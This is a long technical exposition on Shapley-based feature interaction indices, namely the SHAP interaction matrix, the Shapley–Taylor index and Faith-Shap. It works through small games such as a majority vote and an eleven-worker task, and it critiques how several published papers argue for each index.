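The polynomial's coefficients are the sums of v over sets of the same size: 80 with both features known, 40 + 40 with one known and 20 with none. To get the SII of a pair, the algorithm divides out the two features' factors, takes a weighted average of the remaining coefficients, and multiplies the result by (2 − 1)(2 − 1), with one (2 − 1) for each feature. Here only 20 remains, so the SII is 20. For fever alone, 40 + 20y remains, and its coefficients average 30, which is the Shapley value. The same method works for larger sets, with more factors.

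The algorithm needs only one pass through the tree, but it has to update many sets of features along the way. With 20 features, computing all pairs takes about 19 times as much work as computing the Shapley values, and computing all sets of seven takes up to 27,132 times as much. Muschalik and colleagues computed interactions up to order seven for one prediction in a German credit dataset with 20 features. The interactions were small by order five and almost zero at orders six and seven. Replacing the weights gives other indices, such as the Shapley–Taylor index.

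### What the cells of the matrix contain

Lundberg and colleagues call the diagonal the main effects and describe it as the impact of a feature after removing all interactions. This is correct only if no interaction involves more than two features. The three-feature flat has a three-way coefficient of −30, and its matrix is:

| | View | Balcony | Top floor | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | 35 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 55 |
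| Balcony | 17.5 | 25 | −7.5 | 35 |
| Top floor | 2.5 | −7.5 | 25 | 20 |

The separate effects of the three features are 30, 20 and 20, so every diagonal cell is too high by 5. Each Shapley value includes a third of the three-way coefficient, but subtracting the two pair cells in the same row removes half of the coefficient. This leaves −1/6 of the coefficient, which is 5, on the diagonal. For a four-way coefficient, the remainder is −1/4 of it.

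Even without higher-order interactions, the diagonal depends on the background data. In the fever tree, a fever changes the output only if the person also has a cough, yet its diagonal cell is 20 because half of the background rows have a cough. A diagonal cell above 0 therefore doesn't show that a feature can affect the output on its own. If each symptom occurred independently in one person in ten, the diagonal cells would fall to 7.2 and the SII would rise to 64.8 for the same tree and patient.

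The pair cells contain higher-order effects too. The balcony and the top floor have an SII of −15, although they don't interact in a flat without a view. This score comes entirely from the three-way effect and equals half its coefficient. Readers can't tell this from the matrix, and in other models the same mixing can inflate a pair's score or reverse its sign.

A plot over many predictions can suggest how large the effects of interactions among three or more features are. The value v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S, so the Möbius coefficient for S does too. If two people have the same age and sex but different interaction values for that pair, the difference must come from interactions with at least one more feature. Likewise, people with the same blood pressure can have different diagonal values for it only if the model contains interactions among three or more features.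 The narrow curve in the smaller mortality model therefore suggests that these effects are small, but it doesn't prove it, because only a sixth of each three-way coefficient reaches the diagonal and several coefficients can cancel.

### Does the interaction exist outside the model?

A logistic regression without product terms is additive in the log-odds, so under marginal filling all its off-diagonal SHAP interaction values are 0 on that scale for any dataset. Boosted trees fitted to the same data may have large off-diagonal values. Thackshanaramana (2026) argues in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that the type of model also determines Shapley values, even when models agree on their predictions.

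The study covers 24 datasets, four kinds of tree ensemble and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana kept the test cases that all five models assigned to the same class (68% on average) and compared the models' feature rankings by SHAP value. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In a dataset on income, marital status, relationship and occupation mostly ranked highest for XGBoost (a boosted-tree program), while education, sex and age ranked highest for the logistic regression. An auditor looking for an effect of sex might therefore question only the logistic regression.

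Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. According to the proof, two tree models with the same predictions have the same SHAP values because these depend only on the function a model computes. A tree and a linear model supposedly still have different values because only the tree's contain a term for the interaction. But if SHAP values depend only on the function, a tree and a linear model that compute the same function must also have the same values.

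The proof seems to work because "the same predictions" changes its meaning. A linear model that scores one point for fever and one for cough, and flags anyone above 1.5, flags exactly the same people as the fever tree. If we explain the flags, both models define the same game and have the same interaction. If we explain the scores, the linear model has no interaction, but then agreement on the flags no longer guarantees that two trees have the same SHAP values either. (Path-dependent filling breaks the premise anyway, as the two fever trees show.)

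Curvature alone, without interactions, could also produce part of the gap between the models. The paper claims that trees and linear models would be equivalent if the true relationship were additive, but trees can also fit curves. Lundberg and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index, with no interaction in the log-odds. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model gave more credit to irrelevant features, while boosted trees kept using the right two.

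The measurements have problems of their own:

- The models are not equally accurate. XGBoost classified 82.7% of test cases correctly on average, and the logistic regression 79.2%.
- The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the linear model, so part of the gap may come from different ways of filling in absent features. With LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each prediction, the gap on five datasets was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the decrease to LIME's linear approximation, which is also possible.
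- In what the paper calls its central result, XGBoost models trained on the same rows with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, against 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. With XGBoost's default settings, every tree uses all rows and columns, so the seed probably changed nothing and the study compared each model with itself.
- Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, barely higher than the 0.51 to 0.53 between different types of model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the argument.

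The study still shows that models that put a person in the same class can rank different features highest, so neither ranking can be read as a fact about the world. The same caution applies to interactions. One way to check whether the data support them is to fit boosted trees with a depth of one. Each tree uses a single feature, so the model can contain curves but no interactions. If deeper trees predict no better on new data, there is little evidence for an interaction, however large the off-diagonal cells are. A linear model is a poor substitute for the depth-one trees because it leaves out curves as well as interactions. The mortality trees predicted better than a linear model, but this could be due to curved effects such as that of blood pressure, where the risk starts to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg.

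## A three-way product and a majority vote: the Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Agarwal and Sundararajan proposed the Shapley–Taylor index in 2020 as a replacement for the Shapley interaction index (SII), which averages a pair's discrete derivatives over contexts. They argued, using two small games, that the SII exaggerates some interactions and gives others a strange sign. Both games contain an interaction among three features, and the two indices differ in how much of it they assign to the pairs.

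### Three separate effects and a product

The first game is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its value is 1 with one feature present, 2 with two and 3 + c with all three.

For any pair, the discrete derivative is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 without the third feature and (3 + c) − 2 − 2 + 1 = c with it. The SII weights the two cases equally, so each pair gets c/2. The three pairs sum to 3c/2, although the product contributes only c. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this inflation, and it grows with the number of features in the product. If the function is just a product of n features that equals 1 when all are present, each pair gets 1/(n − 1), so the pairs sum to n/2, or 5 for ten features.

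To get main effects, they subtract half of each pair score from a feature's Shapley value, as in the SHAP matrix. The Shapley value is 1 + c/3, so the main effect is

1 + c/3 − ½(c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

The paper gives the main effect as 1 − c/3 instead and concludes that it is negative when c is above 3. The conference version has the same figure. This is a slip, because the main effects and pairs must add up to 3 + c. With 1 − c/6 they do: 3 − c/2 + 3c/2 = 3 + c. With 1 − c/3 they add up to 3 + c/2. The main effect is negative only when c is above 6.

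The complaint still applies after the correction. At c = 12, each feature has a main effect of −1, even though it never lowers the output. It adds 1 when it enters alone and 13 when it enters last.

The objection that the SII inflates interactions is weaker. If a pair interacts by c in one of two equally weighted contexts and not in the other, c/2 is the correct average. The three pairs' averages all describe the same product, and the definition of the SII doesn't require them to add up to c.

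### A majority vote

The second game is a majority vote, in which the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present. When the third feature is absent, the other two are both needed, as in AND, so their discrete derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. When it is present, either of the other two is enough, as in OR, and the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The SII averages the two derivatives, so every pair gets 0.

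The triple gets −2 because each of the three pairs has a Möbius coefficient of 1, for a total of 3, but the full vote is worth only 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues find both this score and the pairs' score of zero unintuitive, since a majority first arises with two votes and one would expect the pairs to have a nonzero score.

They also added up the SII over all sets of voters, from single voters to the full electorate, and plotted the total as the electorate grows. Direct calculation gives these totals for odd numbers of voters:

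| Voters | Single voters | Sets in between | Full set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | −14 | −20 | −33 |
| 9 | 1 | 120 | 70 | 191 |

The total keeps changing sign and its size grows without limit, although the value of the vote never exceeds 1. The pairs contribute 0 in every row.

Counting explains the alternating sign, though Dhamdhere and colleagues see no intuitive reason for it. With five voters, each of the ten triples can pass the motion, so each has a coefficient of 1. A set of four contains four triples but has a value of only 1, so its coefficient is −3. The coefficients of the ten triples and five sets of four add up to 10 − 15 = −5, so the full set needs a coefficient of 6 to bring its value back to 1. The coefficients at each set size correct the excess left by the size below. Adding two voters adds one more round of correction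 before the full set, which reverses the sign of the full set's coefficient.

These large coefficients come from the game, not from the SII. The Shapley–Taylor index also gives the triple −2 when it reports sets of up to three, as *Joint Shapley values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) confirms in a table. Each pair then gets 1 and each single voter 0, so the scores add up to 1. The SII's total is not 1 because its single-voter scores are Shapley values, which already add up to 1.

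### How the Shapley–Taylor index works

The user chooses the order of explanation, k. The score of a set with fewer than k features is its discrete derivative in the empty context, which is its Möbius coefficient. At k = 2, for example, a single feature's score is what it adds when no other feature is present.

For a set S of exactly k features, the index is computed the same way as for pairs. In each ordering of all n features, the context is the set of features that come before every member of S. The index is the discrete derivative of S in that context, averaged over all orderings.

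In closed form, the score is

(k/n) · Σ Δ(S, T) / C(n − 1, t),

where the sum runs over every context T without members of S, t is the size of T, Δ(S, T) is the discrete derivative, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. For a pair among three features, this gives the weights 2/3 and 1/3. At k = 1 it is the Shapley value.

The random order also shows why the index is efficient. In any one order, an interaction among more than k features contributes to the derivative of S only if S consists of the interaction's last k members, since the context must contain all the others. Exactly one set of size k therefore receives the full interaction. Averaging over all orders gives each of the interaction's subsets of size k an equal share, so each pair gets a third of a three-way interaction or a sixth of a four-way interaction.

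The scores add up in every order, so their averages also add up whatever probabilities the orders are given, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out. Efficiency therefore doesn't require all orders to be equally likely. The features are treated alike to satisfy symmetry.

### The interaction distribution axiom

Linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency leave the scores undetermined at k = 2, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom, which applies to pure interactions. A pure interaction among the features in T is a function that returns c if all of T is present and 0 otherwise. The axiom requires every smaller subset of T to get a score of 0, unless it has k features.

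The five axioms determine the index. Every game is a sum of pure interactions, one for each Möbius coefficient, so by linearity it is enough to score a single interaction with coefficient c on a feature set T. The dummy axiom gives 0 to any set containing a feature outside T. If T has fewer than k features, the new axiom gives 0 to all its smaller subsets, so by efficiency T gets all of c. If T has k features or more, the new axiom gives 0 to every subset with fewer than k features, so the subsets of size k split c, equally by symmetry.

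Other rules are efficient too. In the published version, Dhamdhere and colleagues mention one that applies the Shapley value twice. It computes each feature's Shapley value within every set of features, treats the results as a new game, and divides that game using the Shapley value again. For the product game, this gives each feature 1 + c/9 and each pair 2c/9, which add up to 3 + c. They left open which axiom would uniquely determine this rule. The interaction distribution axiom is a decision to keep higher-order interactions out of the single-feature scores, and someone who wants those interactions included has no reason to accept the axiom.

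### The link to a Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion expresses a function's value at one point in terms of its derivatives at another. If the expansion stops early, a remainder term accounts for the rest exactly. Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that their index is such an expansion of Owen's multilinear extension, the polynomial in which each feature can be partly present.

For the product game, let all three features be present to the same degree t. The polynomial becomes g(t) = 3t + ct³, which rises from 0 at t = 0 to 3 + c at t = 1. At k = 2, the expansion around 0 stops after the first derivative, which is 3. These are the three main effects of 1. The remainder is

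∫ (1 − t) · g″(t) dt = ∫ (1 − t) · 6ct dt = c,

with t running from 0 to 1, and each of the three pairs gets a third of it. With a larger k, the expansion has more exact terms and a smaller part of the game usually ends up in the remainder.

The SII and the Shapley–Taylor index both integrate a pair's mixed derivative along the same line. In this game, the derivative is ct. The SII weights every t equally, which gives c/2. The Shapley–Taylor index weights the derivative by 2(1 − t), which favours points near the baseline and gives c/3.

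### Both games under both indices

| | Product game, SHAP matrix | Product game, Shapley–Taylor | Majority vote, SHAP matrix | Majority vote, Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each single feature | 1 − c/6 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Each pair | c/2 | c/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sum of all scores | 3 + c | 3 + c | 1 | 1 |

In the product game, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each feature its coefficient of 1 from the formula and divides c among the pairs. In the majority vote, it assigns the whole outcome to pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this correct because one vote alone is not a majority.

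The table also shows that efficiency isn't enough to choose between the indices. The SHAP matrix also satisfies efficiency once the diagonal is included, and so does Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues define by how well the scores fit v. Faith-Shap and the SHAP matrix give the same scores on both of these games.

The Shapley–Taylor scores still don't show that the interaction in the product game needs all three features, because a model with three separate pair interactions of c/3 each would produce the same scores. Raising k to 3 distinguishes the two models, because the pairs in the product game then get 0 and the triple gets c.

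### Film reviews, house prices and reading comprehension

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index at k = 2 to three trained models. The first was a neural network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. They ran the method on a hundred test reviews and listed five interactions they found interesting. Each score is a fraction of the total change in the model's output.

| Words in the review | Score | Their reading |
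|---|---|---|
| "won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | negation |
| "both" with "inspiring" | 0.1 | intensification |
| "A" with "crisp" | 0.48 | "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review |
| praise for "excellent" singers and a "youthful" diva | −0.224 | the interaction opposes the separate effects |
| "terrific" in a sentence about a named actor and director | −0.545 | the model discounts praise in the third person |

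The pair "A" and "crisp" is the most useful of these. "A" has almost no effect alone, and few people would have guessed that the model uses it as a sign of where the review begins.

The second model was a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston from 13 features, with absent features set to their training averages. Most of the influential pairs had an interaction opposite in sign to the features' separate effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues call these features substitutes and think that correlation explains the pattern, though they describe the same pattern in the film reviews as complementarity. Correlation can't produce an interaction directly when absent features are set to fixed values, but it could have led the forest to learn overlapping rules for features that carry the same information.

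The third was a reading-comprehension model, which searches a paragraph for the answer to a question. The interactions showed which words the model matched, such as "percentage" in a question with "percent" in the paragraph.

These examples show that the scores can be interpreted, but they don't test whether the Shapley–Taylor index is better than the SII, because the paper doesn't report SII scores for the same inputs. For the two text models, the paper computes interactions only among a small group of words that another method, Integrated Gradients, rated as influential. A word whose effects cancel across contexts could get a low rating and be excluded before its interactions were computed.

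That shortcut was necessary because the exact scores at order k require all 2ⁿ values of the game. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest estimating them by sampling random orderings of the features. Scores below order k take little compute, and at k = 2 the single-feature scores need only n + 1 values. More recent work focuses on models whose structure makes it unnecessary to compute all 2ⁿ values. Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, express the index with tensors and argue that the difficulty depends on how the model is represented, not on the index. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* derives a formula for tree models that stand in for the original model.

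### Scores from the empty context

The index scores sets of fewer than k features using only the empty context, ignoring how they behave when other features are present. It assigns all higher-order interactions to sets of size k. Tsai and colleagues argue that this makes both kinds of score less faithful to the model.

The three-feature flat from the beginning shows the effect on single features. At k = 2, the balcony's Shapley–Taylor score is 20, which is what it adds to a low-floor flat with no view. But the model is pricing a top-floor flat with a view, where the balcony adds 310 − 270 = 40. The pair scores also include part of the three-way effect, as they do under the SII.

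Harris and colleagues make a similar complaint about the majority vote, where the index gives single voters 0 even though a voter who joins one other supporter passes the motion. Their joint Shapley values instead measure the average amount that a set adds when its members arrive together. At k = 2, each voter gets 1/9 and each pair gets 2/9. But a set whose members have large separate effects can have a high joint value without any interaction, so joint Shapley values don't replace an interaction index.

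Dhamdhere and colleagues explained the absorption in the published version of 2020, before either of these criticisms appeared. If an explanation stops at order k and must add up, its scores have to absorb the higher-order interactions, just as the Shapley value divides every interaction among single features. This answers half of the objection, but it doesn't explain why a single feature should be scored in one context at k = 2 when it was scored in all of them at k = 1. For the same majority vote, a voter's score falls from 1/3 to 0 when the user raises k from 1 to 2, and a pair's score rises from 1/3 to 1 when the user raises k from 2 to 3.

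The scores at order k also give more weight to the empty context. In a review of 15 words, the context with no other words carries 13% of the weight for a pair, while the context with all 13 other words, which is the review as written, carries less than 1%. The SII gives each size of context the same weight, about 7%. A text model has usually not been trained on two-word reviews, so the Shapley–Taylor index gives the most weight to some of the model's least reliable outputs.

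### Is the majority vote's zero an error?

The zero is correct as an average, but it doesn't mean that the two votes don't interact. Their interaction is +1 when the third vote is absent, because both are needed for a majority, and −1 when it is present, because either one is enough. If the third vote is present with probability p, the expected interaction is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that the SII is the average of such expected interactions over all values of p from 0 to 1, which here is 0.

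The Shapley–Taylor score is 1/3 because the index weights the context without the third vote twice as heavily as the context with it, so the two effects no longer cancel. This weighting isn't a better way of detecting interactions, because it makes effects cancel in other games. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if exactly two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. Each pair has an interaction of 1 without the third feature and −2 with it. The SII is −1/2, but the Shapley–Taylor score is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. The single features also get 0, so every Shapley–Taylor score at k = 2 is the same as for a constant model.

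The Shapley–Taylor index also gives each pair 1/3 and each voter 0 when a motion needs all three votes, so these values don't identify a majority vote. Single voters get 0 under both rules, and efficiency and symmetry then require the three pairs to split the total of 1 equally. The SII distinguishes the two rules, giving each pair 0 for majority and 1/2 for unanimity. With nine voters, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/36 whether the motion needs two, five or nine votes. The SII gives each pair 0 for every threshold from two to eight and 1/8 for nine, so it doesn't distinguish most of the rules either.

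Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, describe each method by its rule for distributing pure interactions and argue that the right rule depends on the user's goal. The majority vote has a pure interaction of 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. The SII adds −1 to each pair from the triple's interaction, and the Shapley–Taylor index adds −2/3.

Suppose all three voters supported a motion, and someone asks how two of the votes work together given the third. That interaction is −1, since either of the two voters could have stayed away without changing the outcome. Neither result matches this value, and the Shapley–Taylor score even has the opposite sign. With three features, it is easy to report the interaction both without the third vote (1) and with it (−1), and a reader who has these two numbers doesn't need the average.

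## A game with eleven workers: the Faith-Shap index

With three features, a reader can look at a pair in both of its contexts, but with eleven, a pair has 512 contexts and a score has to average over them. Tsai and colleagues choose the average indirectly, by finding the scores that, when added up, come closest to v across all sets of features. They call the result Faith-Shap, the faithful Shapley interaction index.

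### Shapley values as a best fit

The idea comes from an older result about single features. We can give each feature a score and predict the value of any set by adding the scores of its features to the starting value. Usually no scores get all 2ⁿ values right, so we choose the ones that minimize the total squared error, with some sets weighted more heavily than others. Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the Shapley values solve this problem for one particular choice of weights, if the predictions for the empty set and the full set have to be exact.

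In the two-feature flat, let a be the score of the view and b the score of the balcony. The prediction for the full flat is exact only if a + b = 100. The view alone adds 30 and the balcony alone adds 20, so the errors are 30 − a and 20 − b, which then add up to −50. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, at −25 each. This gives a = 55 and b = 45, the Shapley values.

For n features, the weight of a set with s features, where s is between 1 and n − 1, is

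μ(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With eleven features, a single-feature set has a weight of 1/11 and a set of five has a weight of 1/1,386. Because there are 462 sets of five, together they have a third as much weight as the eleven single-feature sets.

### Adding pairs to the fit

To score interactions, Tsai and colleagues add more terms to the prediction and keep the weights and the two constraints. At k = 2, the prediction for a set is the starting value plus the scores of its features and of all pairs inside it. At higher orders, it also includes the scores of larger sets, up to size k. The best-fitting scores are the Faith-Shap index. At k = 1 they are the Shapley values. If v has no Möbius coefficients above order k, the fit is exact, as *TT-FSI* notes, and the scores are the Möbius coefficients.

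Faith-Shap's scores minimise a weighted squared error, with a positive, finite weight on every set between the empty and the full one. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only index defined by such a fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. All such fits satisfy linearity. Symmetry holds only if the weights depend only on the size of the set, and efficiency holds only if the empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces exact predictions there. The dummy axiom then determines the remaining weights. The least-squares requirement replaces the extra axioms behind the Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Shapley–Taylor index.

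Without efficiency, the other three axioms leave two numbers free: the share of the weight on sets that contain a given feature, and the share on sets that contain a given pair. Setting them to 1/2 and 1/4 gives every set the same weight. Tsai and colleagues call the resulting index Faith-Banzhaf. Its predictions for the empty and full sets can be wrong, so its scores don't have to add up to the model's prediction. In place of efficiency, it satisfies a merging rule. If two features always enter together, the merged feature's score at k = 1 is the sum of the two original scores, and a similar rule holds for larger sets at higher orders.

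The equal-weight fit predates the name Faith-Banzhaf. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) describes the fit's leading coefficients as the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages a set's discrete derivatives equally over all contexts. At k = 2, the pair scores of Faith-Banzhaf are therefore the Banzhaf interaction index, but the single-feature scores are new.

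### The product of three features

Suppose a model returns 1 if all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, and that k = 2. By symmetry, each feature has the same score a and each pair has the same score b. Efficiency requires 3a + 3b = 1, so the prediction is a for one feature and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for two. The correct value is 0 in both cases, and with three features, all sets of one or two features have the same weight. We therefore minimise a² + (a + 1/3)², which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

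The Faith-Banzhaf column below follows from a formula in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*.

| | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Score of each feature | −1/6 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Score of each pair | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Prediction for one feature | −1/6 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Prediction for two features | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
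| Prediction for all three | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |
| Total squared error | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/8 |

Faith-Shap has half the squared error of the Shapley–Taylor index, but it gives each feature a negative score even though no feature ever lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues disliked the main effects in the SHAP matrix for the same reason, and those main effects have the same values as the Faith-Shap scores here. With three features and k = 2, Faith-Shap always agrees with the SHAP matrix once the two halves of each pair score are added together. With four features they can differ. A four-way product gives each pair 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/3 under the SII.

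The scores are also the same for this product as for a model that really subtracts 1/6 for each feature and adds 1/2 for each pair. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove a general version of this for conditional filling. Faith-Shap of order k can always be used to tell which of several candidate models is the true one only if none of them has interactions above order k.

### Eleven workers and one task

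To compare the indices, Tsai and colleagues use a game in which up to eleven people work on a task. Each worker contributes 1, but the task needs at least two people. Each pair of workers lowers the group's value by p, because the two may fail to cooperate. A group's value is 0 if it has fewer than two workers, and otherwise the number of workers minus p times the number of pairs. At p = 0.1, two workers produce 1.9, five produce 4.0 and all eleven produce 5.5.

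The discrete derivative for a pair depends on how many other workers are present:

- With none, it is (2 − p) − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 − p, because neither worker can do the task alone.
- With one, it is (3 − 3p) − 2(2 − p) + 0 = −1 − p, because either worker is enough to get the task started.
- With two or more, it is −p.

Each index is a weighted average of these three numbers. The columns for other workers show how the weight is divided.

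| Index | No others | One other | Two or more | Pair score | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 2/11 | 9/55 | 36/55 | 1/5 − p | 0.1 | 0 |
| SII | 1/10 | 1/10 | 4/5 | 1/10 − p | 0 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/22 | 9/110 | 48/55 | 1/110 − p | −0.091 | −0.191 |
| Banzhaf | 1/512 | 9/512 | 251/256 | −7/512 − p | −0.114 | −0.214 |

For example, the Faith-Shap calculation is 2/22 − 9/110 − p = 1/110 − p. (The paper prints the Banzhaf scores as −0.113 and −0.213.) At p = 0.1, the same two workers help each other according to the Shapley–Taylor index, don't interact according to the SII, and get in each other's way according to Faith-Shap and Banzhaf.

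The weights can be derived from Owen's multilinear extension. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap's pair scores weight the pair's derivative by 6t(1 − t) along the extension's diagonal, where every worker is present to the same degree t. This weight is largest at t = 1/2 and falls to 0 at t = 0 and t = 1, whereas the SII weights every t equally and the Shapley–Taylor index gives more weight to small t.

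### How well the scores reproduce the game

Tsai and colleagues argue that each worker's score should be close to 1 and each pair's close to −p. At p = 0.1, Faith-Shap comes near both, giving each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each worker 0, because that score depends only on what the worker produces alone. At p = 0.2, all Shapley–Taylor scores are 0, even though a group of five workers produces 3.

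The next table adds up the scores at k = 2 to predict the value of groups of different sizes, with p = 0.1.

| Workers | True value | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf | SHAP matrix | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.86 | 4.01 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.45 | 5.41 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.35 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

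Both least-squares indices fit the game well except on groups of one worker. If each worker produced 1 alone, the game would consist of separate effects of 1 and pair effects of −p, and all the indices would give each pair −p. They disagree because the eleven one-worker groups, out of 2,048 groups, produce 0 instead. Those zeros create Möbius coefficients of every order, from −3 for each group of three to −11 for the full group. The paper states elsewhere that its example games have no terms above order two. This is a slip, because if it were true, Faith-Shap would reproduce the game exactly and give each pair its Möbius coefficient, 1.9.

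The paper's own comparison makes the SII look worse than this table does, because it adds the pairwise SII to the ordinary Shapley values, which already contain the interactions. At p = 0.2, this sum predicts −5.5 for the full group, whose true value is 0. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* warns against this use of the SII because the index's scores for pairs are extra information, not shares of the total. Replacing the Shapley values with the diagonal of the SHAP matrix makes the prediction for the full group correct.

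### What a well-chosen example can prove

The paper uses the two values of p at which a competing index is exactly 0, which are 0.1 for the SII and 0.2 for the Shapley–Taylor index. At p = 0.3, all four indices would be negative. At p = 0.005, Faith-Shap too would be positive, even though the pair's interaction is negative in 511 of its 512 contexts.

A second game in the same paper reverses the signs. Eleven family members consider running wind turbines, and building several at once brings a discount, so one would expect positive interactions. But the family already owns one turbine, which makes the first member unusually profitable. As in the first game, this exception for a group of one makes the indices disagree, with pair scores of −0.29 for Shapley–Taylor, −0.12 for the SII, 0.07 for Faith-Shap and 0.09 for Banzhaf. The paper's text mentions only the two Banzhaf indices as capturing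 the positive effect, but in its table the Faith-Shap score is also positive.

Each index looks best in the examples its authors chose. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, and their Shapley–Taylor index returned the 1 in front of each single feature. Tsai and colleagues used a formula with 1 for each worker and −p for each pair, and their Faith-Shap index nearly returned those values. Both expected answers depend on how the authors wrote the game, and the same game can be written in other ways. If the workers' game is written in Möbius coefficients, the coefficient is 0 for each worker and 2 − p for each pair, followed by many higher-order terms. Someone who starts from that formula will expect a single worker to score 0, as in the Shapley–Taylor index, rather than Faith-Shap's 0.95.

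Such examples show how an index behaves, but they can't show which index is right, because the intuition already includes a decision about which groups are typical and which are exceptions. Starting from a practical question makes that decision explicit. A manager with nobody on the task yet wants the interaction in the empty context, which is 1.9 at p = 0.1. A manager deciding whether to take two people off the full team wants the interaction with the other nine present, which is −0.1.

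### Why the best fit depends on the weights

How closely scores reproduce the model depends on the weight given to each group. When all 2,048 groups in the workers' game count equally, the squared errors add up to 9.2 for Faith-Banzhaf and 42.6 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Banzhaf minimises this total by definition, and 77% of the groups it counts have between four and seven workers. It also has a smaller error under Faith-Shap's own weights if we leave out the empty and full groups, at 0.71 compared with 0.95. Faith-Shap is the best fit under these weights only among scores that are exact for those two groups, so requiring efficiency reduces overall accuracy on the other groups.

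The SII is also a best fit, under different weights. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) start from the Shapley values' predictions and fit the pair scores to the remaining errors. They prove that the best-fitting scores are the pairwise SII if the weights become infinite for sets that are empty, full, or one feature away from either. The proof requires at least four features, and for higher orders they have only a conjecture that held up in numerical checks. Usually no pair scores can make the predictions exact for all the sets with infinite weight, so the fit balances the errors. In the workers' game, the SHAP matrix predicts 0.5 too much for a set of one worker and 0.5 too little for a set of ten.

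Fumagalli and colleagues also object that Faith-Shap's scores depend directly on k, which makes explanations of different orders hard to relate. At p = 0.1, a worker's score is 0.5 at k = 1, 0.95 at k = 2 and 0 at k = 11. The pairwise SII doesn't change with k, although the single-feature scores need adjusting for all the scores to add up. Another objection is that nobody had found a way to write Faith-Shap's lower-order scores as averages of discrete derivatives. At k = 2, for example, a pair's score of −0.091 is an average over contexts, but no such description was known for a single worker's 0.95.

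Other choices lead to other indices. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) weights the sets according to probabilities and obtains a family of interaction indices, with the SII as a kind of average over the family. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) obtains another index by fitting a different type of function to the game. Tsai and colleagues suggest that larger sets could have more weight when the features are parts of an image. In their example, the full set has ten times the weight of a set with one part missing. The resulting index would satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy, but not efficiency.

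The same reasoning applies to text. Faith-Shap gives a single word the same weight as the text with one word missing, although a language model is less reliable on single words.

### Film reviews and bank customers

A least-squares definition is practical because one can estimate the scores by sampling some of the sets, querying the model on them and solving the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) uses this approach even for ordinary Shapley values. It first fits a polynomial with interaction terms, because a closer fit to v gives better estimates.

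Tsai and colleagues tested the approach on two models. The first was the language model BERT, trained to predict whether a film review is positive from its first two sentences, with 82% accuracy. They explained its predictions for 50 reviews of 15 words each. The second was a boosted-tree model with 17 features and 90.5% accuracy on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. For each index, they counted the model evaluations needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001.

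| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | 3,960 | 10,422 |

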